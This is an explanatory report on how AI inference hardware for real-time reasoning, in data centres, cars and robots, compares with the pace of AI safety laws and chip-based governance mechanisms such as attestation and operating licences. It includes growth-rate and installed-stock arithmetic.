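# Can safety frameworks keep pace with AI hardware for real-time autonomous reasoning?

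## What is real-time reasoning hardware, and what would keeping pace mean?

Real-time reasoning hardware loosely means computer chips that run an AI model fast enough for it to reason about a situation and act before the situation changes. Some of these chips fill racks in data centres and run models that respond to people or other software within seconds. Others sit inside cars and robots, where the model often has only a fraction of a second to respond. The chips matter to AI policy because of a proposal that governments and companies should design safety rules and chips together, so that a chip's sale, or even its continued operation, depends on meeting a safety requirement. Supporters see the chip as one of the few physical points where a rule about AI can be enforced. Critics expect such conditions to be easy to evade and to burden honest buyers.

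### Training, inference and thinking time

Training produces an AI model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that store what the model has learned. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that training takes weeks, while inference serves live requests that need a response in seconds or less.

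A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. It first processes the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill. In the next phase, called decode, it writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. Decode takes much longer in a reasoning model, which works through the problem in steps by writing many intermediate "thought" tokens before it answers. This improves the answers but lengthens the wait. The model's inference budget is the amount of computation it may use in this way on one task.

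The wait depends on the chip. A coding agent that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and output takes 50 seconds at 100 tokens a second, but about 1.5 seconds on the fastest system NVIDIA sells for the purpose.

For a lot of work, faster reasoning is only a convenience, since a mathematical problem, for example, does not change while the model thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the name "real-time reasoning" to harder cases such as traffic, where hazards appear and other agents move while the model is still thinking. In this strict sense, reasoning is real-time if it finishes before a deadline set by the outside world. Chip makers use the phrase more loosely, as when NVIDIA (2025) promised "real-time reasoning inference" in announcing its robot computer.

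Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, turned the idea into a simple loop. The environment advances at a fixed interval, applying the model's action if one is ready and otherwise treating the model as having done nothing. They trained a small model on the video games Frogger and Snake with the game frozen while it reasoned, then tested it with the game running. At the highest time pressure, 50 tokens per interval, it lost at least 97% of its reward. Training with the game running recovered most of the loss. On the Snake tasks used in training, the score at that pressure rose from 0.02 to 0.85. This suggests that part of the problem is learned behavior that developers can change through training.

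Tests of much larger models suggest that the rest is harder to train away. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve leading models on 50 games and web tasks, such as winning a live auction before it closes. The best success rate in real time was 44%. Claude Opus 5, set to reason at length, solved 70% of the tasks when the clock stopped during its thinking and 14% when the clock kept running. In one board game with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit but kept re-checking coordinates for 12.5 seconds and ran out of time.

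In the variant most informative about hardware, Tang and colleagues made simulated time pass at a fixed rate per token, so they could change the speed of an imaginary chip without changing the model. Claude Opus 5 on its low reasoning setting solved 30% of the tasks at 32 tokens per simulated second and 62% when tokens took no time. Kimi-K3, a Chinese open model, went from 22% to 60%. A faster chip would therefore make these models considerably better at acting in a changing world, with no further training. Speed alone is not enough, though. Jev 1.13, a model built for quick decisions, answered in under a second but completed only 8% of the tasks in all three of its attempts.

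### Why memory limits speed

During decode, a chip's speed depends mostly on how fast it can fetch numbers from memory, and less on how much arithmetic it can do.

To write one token, the chip must read the model's weights out of memory, and it must read them again for the next token. Divide the memory bandwidth (bytes moved per second) by the bytes read per token, and the result is a ceiling on speed for a single user:

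tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model that reads 50 gigabytes (GB) of weights per token can write at most 160 tokens a second (8,000 ÷ 50) on a chip that moves 8 terabytes (TB) a second. On a robot's module that moves 273 GB a second, the same model can write fewer than six.

Arithmetic speed hardly affects how fast a chip can decode. In the roofline model, a chip's useful work is capped at the smaller of its peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations it performs on each byte it fetches. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts that number of operations at about two for decode. According to NVIDIA's specification, its current data-centre chip, the Rubin GPU, can perform 17.5 thousand trillion 8-bit operations a second and move 19.2 TB a second. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does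 most AI work.) It could therefore do roughly 900 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. With one byte per weight, the arithmetic units could support 175,000 tokens a second for the 50 GB model, but the memory bandwidth limits the chip to 384.

Operators recover much of this waste by batching, or serving many users each time the chip reads the weights. Batching raises the chip's total output but doesn't give any single user or robot a faster answer.

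Real systems can fall well short of this ceiling. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports single-user decoding on four NVIDIA chips. The slow L4 reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth and the much faster H100 only 27%, so the simple division overstated the benefit of the faster chip about threefold. Long tasks also increase the amount of data to be read, because for every token the model re-reads the key-value cache, its running store of everything it has processed. At long context, this cache can be about as large as the weights or larger, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

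Developers can change a system's design to generate tokens faster on the same hardware. A mixture-of-experts model divides its weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token, so it reads far less than its full size. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so each reading of the large model's weights can yield more than one token. The limit of 160 tokens a second therefore applies only to a plain design that reads 50 GB for every token.

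### Data-centre chips and on-board computers

The makers' specifications show how far apart the two settings are. The last column applies the division above to a model that reads 50 GB per token.

| Hardware | Setting | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | Data centre | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 384 tokens/s |
| Groq 3 LPX rack (256 chips) | Data centre | 128 GB on-chip | 40,000 TB/s | Other limits bind first |
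| Jetson T5000 | Robot | 128 GB | 0.273 TB/s | 5.5 tokens/s |
| Jetson T4000 | Robot | 64 GB | 0.273 TB/s | 5.5 tokens/s |
| Jetson T3000 (due early 2027) | Robot | 32 GB | 0.273 TB/s | Model does not fit |

The Groq 3 LPX is the clearest example of a machine designed around decode. Its chips keep the weights in SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor itself. Each chip moves 150 TB of data a second, nearly eight times as much as a Rubin GPU, but holds only 500 MB, according to NVIDIA. A 50 GB model therefore needs at least 100 chips. In January 2026, Ma and Patterson judged SRAM alone insufficient because language models had outgrown it. NVIDIA addresses this by pooling 256 chips in a rack, adding 12 TB of ordinary memory, and pairing the rack with Rubin GPUs that can take over the prefill.

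The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second from Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion weights, on this system in NVIDIA's own data centre. NVIDIA estimates that today's popular coding agents run at closer to 60. If bandwidth were the only limit, the system could generate hundreds of times more than 3,431 tokens a second. At such speeds, the fixed time that chips spend coordinating each small transfer becomes a serious obstacle, and much of the LPX design aims to reduce it. NVIDIA announced full production of the rack in August 2026.

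A car or a robot cannot carry such a rack. NVIDIA's Thor family of on-board computers consists of Jetson modules for robots and DRIVE AGX Thor for vehicles. The largest Jetson module, the T5000, runs on 40 to 130 watts, according to NVIDIA's *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025). It has plenty of memory and respectable computing power, but its memory bandwidth of 273 GB a second is about a seventieth of a Rubin GPU's. NVIDIA lists the same bandwidth for the vehicle version. The forthcoming T3000 illustrates the importance of bandwidth. It has the same bandwidth as the T5000 but well under half its peak computing power, and NVIDIA says it runs language and robot models about as well.

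Published speeds for the T5000 are consistent with this. With up to eight requests running together, Maheshwari reports a combined 12.6 tokens a second for Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, 79 for Qwen3-32B, and 226 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model similar in size to Qwen3-32B, but it uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token.

Most robots move their arms using vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, rather than large language models. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) timed nineteen configurations on a Jetson Thor. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 took 119 milliseconds per pass, while VLA-0, at the slow end, took 6.3 seconds. Each GR00T pass produces about sixteen movements, which averages out to only 7 milliseconds per movement. If the robot carries out all sixteen at the benchmark's pace of one every 50 milliseconds,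 it acts for 0.8 seconds without using new camera images. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) reports that even π0, a small model, runs only 19 times a second on the same hardware, slower than most cameras deliver frames.

### A deadline on the road

A car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres a second. If its computer takes 100 milliseconds to produce a result, the car moves 3 metres in that time, and the result describes the road from the car's earlier position.

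If this car ran the 50 GB model on a Thor computer, which no manufacturer proposes, it would travel 5.5 metres in the 183 milliseconds needed to generate one token. A modest chain of reasoning, say 40 tokens, would take more than seven seconds, and the car would travel 220 metres in that time, a delay no driver would accept.

Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of reasoning models for driving, shows what manufacturers do propose. The model takes in images from four cameras, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains that a separate component produces the path as a continuous curve because this is much faster than writing it out as 128 tokens. The resulting delay is 99 milliseconds, which corresponds almost exactly to the 3 metres above. But *Training Cars to Reason*, an article from the education company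 DeepLearning.AI, gives that figure for an RTX Pro 6000, a far larger card than anything in the Thor family.

The delay is longer on less powerful hardware. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, ran the openly released version on a small desktop machine. Preparing the inputs alone took about a quarter of a second, and each further token of reasoning added to the total. They then cut the overall delay by up to 69% on the same chip by changing the software, mainly so that several candidate paths shared one chain of reasoning.

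NVIDIA's large Alpamayo models are "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes", according to *LLM Info*, NVIDIA's reference page for the product. Developers use them to train compact models that run in the car on DRIVE AGX Thor. Humanoid robots have a similar division of labour. Maheshwari describes a fast control layer where delay is critical, a planning layer with slightly more time, and a reasoning layer that can be slower. "Real-time autonomous reasoning" in a vehicle therefore tends to mean a small model with a short inference budget, trained with the help of a large one in the cloud. This complicates rule-making, because the model that a regulator would most want to examine is separate from the one that applies the brakes and runs on a different chip.

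### Safety frameworks and the points where a condition could attach

A safety framework states what someone must show or do before building, selling or using an AI system. It can be a law, which binds everyone in its territory and carries penalties. It can be a company policy, which commits a developer to certain tests or protections but which the developer can rewrite. Or it can be a product standard, such as ISO 26262 for the electronics of road vehicles. Standards like this deal with functional safety, which means keeping a machine safe when its electronics or software fail. NVIDIA advertises DRIVE AGX Thor for uses up to ASIL-D, the strictest level in ISO 26262.

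Tying such a framework to hardware means choosing the stage at which it applies to a chip. A chip is sold, often exported, installed in a server or vehicle, and then activated, after which it runs for years.

Governments already impose conditions on chip exports. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. These rules govern where chips go, so an exporter can comply fully without anyone asking what model a chip will run or how that model behaves. A rule about the behaviour of AI systems can likewise be written without regard to where the chips are.

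A check at one stage can also become ineffective at the next. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia. The smuggler installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, then shipped them to China.

For that reason CNAS looked at hardware-enabled mechanisms, which travel with the chip. These are features built into a chip, or the equipment around it, that report, prove or limit how the chip is used. When activated, a chip could provide attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of its identity or the software it has loaded. Google already checks chips in its own data centres similarly. While the chip is running, servers could time its replies to estimate the farthest it could be from them,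 which is one form of location verification. The most demanding proposal is an operating licence that the chip uses up as it works. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops.

These designs use ordinary commercial technology already found in phones, games and servers. Using it to enforce public rules on AI chips was still a proposal when CNAS wrote, and CNAS warned that commercial versions generally do not withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

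### Three senses of keeping pace

People who say that safety rules cannot keep pace with AI hardware may be making any of three complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

In the most familiar sense, which concerns **timing**, a rule keeps pace if it takes effect before the hardware it addresses is in wide use, or soon enough afterwards to make a difference. Delay has a lasting effect because a condition on new sales does not apply to the installed stock, the chips already sold and still running. A rule that requires a new feature in the silicon also has to wait for a new generation of chips.

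Keeping pace also depends on **coverage**, because a rule that arrives on time can still apply to the wrong systems. Many AI rules rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. Moving a finished model from hardware that writes 60 tokens a second to hardware that writes 3,400 doesn't change its training computation, but the model can now meet deadlines that it used to miss. Definitions can also be too narrow. CNAS defined hardware-enabled mechanisms as features of data-centre equipment, which leaves out the computer in a car. CNAS also noted that better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed for any given dangerous capability, so controls meant to block that capability must keep widening.

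The third sense is **whether safeguards act fast enough while the system runs**. A safeguard might be a person with a stop button, a second model that checks the first, or a simple circuit that applies the brakes. In Tang and colleagues' games, human players acted about once every 0.87 seconds. That figure measures how often they clicked, and a trained operator watching for a single signal might react faster. In 0.87 seconds, a car at 108 km/h travels 26 metres, and a Groq 3 LPX running Gemma 4 generates nearly 3,000 tokens. A supervising model is quicker than a person, but it also has to read and generate tokens, on a chip with the same memory limits. An emergency brake with its own sensor may work perfectly in that time, though it has no effect on who buys the chip. An export licence can't help that quickly, however well timed and well aimed it is.

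## How fast are the hardware and the rules moving?

People who say that rules arrive too late usually compare growth rates with legislative timelines. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, and the length of software task that AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Recent AI laws have taken between one and five years to go from first proposal to binding duties. The gap is real, but the two growth rates measure very different things, and neither measures risk.

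### Chip sales

The nine-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the computing power of chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 months, or just over nine. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy NVIDIA's H100 after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

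Chip makers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses company revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports to infer how many chips NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. It converts these chips into "H100 equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents. Most of the 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. Epoch AI is most confident in its NVIDIA figures and least confident in its Amazon figures. The totals include some chips that have been delivered but aren't yet running.

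The database covers data-centre chips, so it gives little information about the computers inside cars and robots. Counting chips by peak arithmetic speed also undervalues those with fast memory. NVIDIA designed the H20 for China to stay within American export limits. Epoch AI counts it as only 0.15 of an H100, although it reads from memory faster, at 4 TB a second against the H100's 3.35.

Epoch AI has since built an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. Jason Li used it in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while capacity for plain 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. Newer chips account for most of the difference. The 4.6 figure is probably the better measure for inference, though it covers a single year and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. It is also a worldwide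 total, so it doesn't show how much sooner any one user or robot gets an answer.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting date. An earlier Epoch AI estimate had total capacity growing 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, because it included the 2023 surge. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI cautions that the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. Sales also come in jumps. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments between two quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

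Much of the growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023. Combined with 2.5-fold growth in sales, that implies buyers are spending about 1.7 times as much each year as the year before. Spending more on the same kind of chip lets more AI systems run, but it doesn't help any of them meet a shorter deadline.

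### Task lengths

The faster of the two growth rates comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the "time horizon" of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

A time horizon measures difficulty, using human working time as the unit. METR pays skilled professionals to complete each task and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve to their results:

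chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check.

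The doubling time seems more robust than the horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The choice of period has a larger effect on the doubling time. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

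Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts more doubt on the early part of METR's trend than on the recent part, because today's horizons are well beyond 30 minutes.

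It is less clear whether the trend carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also finds the gap widening, which suggests that horizons double more slowly in ordinary work than on METR's chart. METR's own newer tests point in a similar direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

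The trend is even weaker evidence for cars and robots. METR (2026) cautioned in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, and put one leading model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A 50% success rate would be far too low for a braking system, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one. The tasks also lack the kind of real-time pressure that sharply cut scores in Tang and colleagues' games.

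### The legislative calendar

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the EU AI Act |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, an AI safety bill |
| January 2025 | A California senator introduces its successor, SB 53 |
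| February 2025 | The AI Act's bans on certain uses begin to apply |
| March 2025 | A New York legislator introduces the RAISE Act |
| May 2025 | Members of Congress introduce the Chip Security Act |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes postponing the AI Act's "high-risk" duties |
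| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
| January 2027 | The RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect |
| 2028 | Illinois's annual audits of AI developers begin |

The EU AI Act has taken effect slowly. Its first bans applied 45 months after the Commission proposed the law, and its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, applied after 51 months. Under the original law, duties for most "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit, were to start in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2027. In 2025 the Commission proposed moving those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, more than six and a half years after it first proposed the duties.

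The American states have been quicker. SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, took 12 months from introduction to taking effect. That slightly understates the time involved, because California's legislature had already spent most of 2024 on an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. New York's RAISE Act will have taken 22 months when it takes effect in January 2027, a date The Paypers confirmed in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will take effect less than six months after its signing, but the audits that distinguish it start a year later, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

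These state laws cover what AI developers do. The Chip Security Act, which is still a bill, would add a location check to chip exports.

### What 18 months of delay amounts to

The Chip Security Act passed the 18-month mark in November 2026, which makes that period a natural one to test. Over 18 months, quarterly chip sales double twice and METR's time horizon doubles five times:

2^(18 ÷ 9) = 4 and 2^(18 ÷ 3.6) = 32

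If a legislature took 18 months to pass a bill, the market would thus be four times as large as when debate began, and models would be able to complete tasks 32 times as long.

The growth rate depends heavily on the measure. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year, and that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

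| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.7 years | 1.8 times |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 9 months | 4 times |
| Largest single data centre | 7 months | 6 times |
| Capacity to run AI agents (one year of data) | 5.5 months | 10 times |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5.2 months | 11 times |
| METR's time horizon | 3.6 months | 32 times |

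The bottom row is also the most sensitive to error, because small errors compound over five doublings. A doubling time 10% longer than 3.6 months would give 23 instead of 32, and one 10% shorter would give 47. With the older seven-month doubling time, the result would be 6.

For a rule that applies only to new chips, the more useful quantity is the share of the installed stock that it doesn't cover. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year and few chips retire, the total stock quadruples in 18 months. If a bill were pending for that long, buyers would acquire three quarters of the computing power in use at the end of the delay without having to meet the bill's conditions. That favors acting quickly, but continued sales would shrink the exempt share once the rule took effect. After another 18 months, chips sold under the rule would make up three quarters of a stock that had quadrupled again.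 Even if sales stopped growing on the day the rule took effect, those chips would make up about 58% of the stock. The older chips would remain exempt, and how much that matters depends on how few of them a dangerous use would need.

### Does the risk grow at the same speed?

Some risks rise without any new chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, worked out how to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. This cost about $1,000 per version. The danger came from the release of a capable model, so tracking chip sales would not have revealed it in advance.

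Chip counts can also overstate the change. If a company buys four times as many chips to serve four times as many customers with the same model, the number of accidents may rise, but the worst thing the model can do stays much the same. In real-time uses, deadlines create thresholds. A robot that needs an answer within 100 milliseconds gains little when its computer's response time falls from 400 milliseconds to 200, but a great deal when it falls from 110 to 90. Steady hardware improvement can therefore leave risk unchanged for years and then change it suddenly.

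Not every rule becomes outdated as quickly as the hardware does. A duty to report a serious incident within a fixed number of hours works equally well when there are four times as many chips. A rule that contains a technical number, such as a cap on chip performance, becomes outdated much faster.

The American export controls illustrate this, and they also show that governments can move quickly when they don't need a new statute. The Commerce Department published the first controls in early October 2022, and all of them were in effect within two weeks. NVIDIA responded nearly as quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the company sold about 28,000 A800s, a version of its A100 chip slowed down to comply, before the end of that year. The government took until October 2023 to tighten the limits, and much of that delay came from recognizing that the original limit was wrong and agreeing on a better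 one. Sales of the H800, also built to comply with the first rule, fell from about 57,000 in the third quarter of 2023 to 20,000 in the fourth, and early in 2024 NVIDIA sold about 139,000 of the new H20. (The quarterly split is approximate because Epoch AI spreads figures from NVIDIA's fiscal quarters across calendar ones.)

### Shortages

Hardware faces delays too. In 2025, the bottlenecks in AI chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, according to Venkat Somala in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (2026) also identifies slow grid connections and scarce power equipment as bottlenecks. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of computing to produce them.

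The nine-month doubling needs no adjustment for these shortages, because the sales figures already include their effect. They do affect the forecast. If memory and packaging plants catch up with demand, sales could grow faster than 2.5 times a year, and if power runs short, more of the chips sold could sit idle.

Construction also gives legislators some notice. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Outsiders can follow its progress. Meta's Hyperion site, for example, should have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest data centre by January 2028. California's SB 53 went from introduction to taking effect in about half the time it takes to build such a site.

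## Why design safety rules and hardware together?

A legislature can pass a safety law within a year, as California did with SB 53, but a chip maker can't add a new security feature to its silicon that quickly. Hence the case for co-design, in which governments and chip makers work out safety requirements while engineers are still designing the chip. Laid out as premises, the case runs:

1. AI chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and only a few firms make them.
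2. Nobody can alter a chip's circuits after manufacture.
3. A new security feature takes years to develop, and more years to spread through the chips in use.
4. Autonomous systems act too quickly for a person to review each action, so the checks on them have to be ready beforehand.
5. Governments and chip makers therefore have to settle the requirements during design.

Different authors supplied these pieces over several years, mostly with data-centre chips in mind. The point about speed fits least well with the rest.

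### Few makers, countable chips

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in detail why governments might regulate AI through chips. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, but a seller can refuse to hand over a chip. Large-scale AI takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A regulator can also measure how much computing a given number of chips provides. A handful of companies dominate several steps of chip production, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips.

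The 19 authors disagreed about which controls on chips, if any, would be desirable. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone, and they thought governments would need other tools for small specialised systems, such as military ones. They used "AI chips" to mean high-end chips for data centres. Their argument therefore mostly excludes the computer in a single car or robot, even though such computers have the shortest deadlines.

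Sastry and colleagues treated chips mainly as things to track and allocate, with enforcement through the chip as one option among several. A month earlier, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, had focused on that option. It proposed a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip that could stop the chip from running without up-to-date firmware or, where a rule required one, a licence. Governments could have the module installed first and decide later what to enforce, which is probably the proposal's most attractive feature for anyone worried about slow legislation.

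### How long a new feature takes

Companies can fix security holes in software with updates, but they can't patch a hole in the silicon itself. CNAS (2022) warned about this in a piece on American chip subsidies, well before the debate about AI licences. It argued that if chip makers neglected on-chip security, the country would ship vulnerable devices and be helpless when an adversary took control of them.

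Private keys are a good example. A chip signs its attestations with a secret number called its private key. If an attacker extracts the key, another device can impersonate the chip, and a replacement key stored in the same leaky circuit would be no safer. NVIDIA's H100 already has a private key, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is unclear how well the chip protects it.

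People usually cite CNAS's estimate that doing better would take 18 months to four years. This was its own judgment of how long leading chip firms would need if they committed to the work. It thought current chips already had much of the architecture, and that the hard part would be making chips that resist tampering or show evidence of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites Aarne, Fist and Withers for the estimate that the feature would take a further four years to become widespread enough to rely on.

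Other estimates differ, partly because they assume different levels of security. The blog article *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* interprets the full CNAS report as saying that chips able to withstand tampering by a state would take four to eight years. It then subtracts about a year for progress since 2024 and adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres.

| Estimate | What engineers would build | Development | Deployment |
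|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, citing Aarne, Fist and Withers | On-chip mechanisms | 1.5–4 years | 4 more years |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | Fully tamper-proof chips | 3–7 years | 3–5 more years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years in total | Included |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | A secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 1–3 years in total | Included |

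These estimates are all informed guesses, and they count from when someone starts the work. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that the major chip firms have not led the effort on tamper resistance. Outside researchers have pursued the flexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which places a second, secure processor beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Funders gave flexHEG projects about $4 million in November 2024, and a team demonstrated an early prototype that month, but the article reports that progress then stalled. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had yet fabricated the design or tested it against physical attack.

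The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, doubts that companies will build such features in time without public support. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes a three-year programme costing around $30 million. The cost is trivial by AI industry standards. The timeline is more of a problem, because the programme would end with a design that industry would still have to put into production.

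Hardware lead times could shrink. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) observes that AI now advances much faster than engineers can design hardware, and recommends using AI at every stage of chip design to catch up. If that works, security features should arrive sooner, as should faster processors, though someone would still have to test the finished product's security by attacking it.

### The chips already sold

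How much the older, exempt chips matter depends on how fast sales grow. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and no chips retire, the total stock grows at the same rate, while the quantity of chips without the feature stays fixed from the day every new chip has it. After T years, the older chips' share of all computing power is:

share = 1 ÷ 2.5^T

The table compares this with a case in which sales stop growing on the day the feature appears.

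| Years after the feature appears | Older chips' share if sales keep growing 2.5-fold | Older chips' share if sales stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% |
| 2 | 16% | 35% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 27% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 21% |

A late start on hardware safety features is less of a setback than much of the literature implies. Older chips would remain the majority only if sales fell sharply. Even with flat sales, they would lose their majority in about 13 months. IFP, by contrast, expects the data centres built over the next few years to contain most of the AI hardware of the future. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets a target of 2027 for similar reasons, since AI development after 2030 may still run on hardware installed before then.

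However, the older chips' share of the stock doesn't start falling until the feature exists, and their number keeps growing until then. At the same growth rate, a two-year delay leaves 6.25 times as much computing power permanently without the feature. Those chips also become more useful as algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, the older chips could train 81 times as many such models after four years, even as their share of the stock fell to 2.6%. A rule meant to govern most AI activity can still work despite this, but a rule meant to stop one dangerous project probably can't.

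Some of the older chips will go out of service, which would lower their share further. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last use in training a leading model, across five recent chip designs. Such a chip can still run models afterwards, so for inference it is safer to assume that old chips stay in service.

The assumption that every new chip has the feature is more fragile. If one in ten new chips lacked it, through exemption or evasion, about 12% of the stock would lack it after four years, and most of those would be new chips.

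This arithmetic doesn't apply to cars, which people keep for much longer and whose sales don't multiply from year to year. If a fleet turns over evenly every 15 years, four years of sales replace only 27% of it. A delay in adding a safety feature that has to be in the car's computer from the start therefore takes much longer to make up for than a delay in adding one to a data-centre chip.

### Ansari's closing window

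Governments can require a feature in every advanced chip only while a few firms in a few friendly countries make them all. Ansari argues that this leverage is eroding because developers are learning to spread training across distant sites, better algorithms need less computing, and chip manufacturing is starting to spread to more countries. Ansari sketches a pessimistic scenario in which the leverage has eroded by about 2032 and an optimistic one in which it lasts until about 2036.

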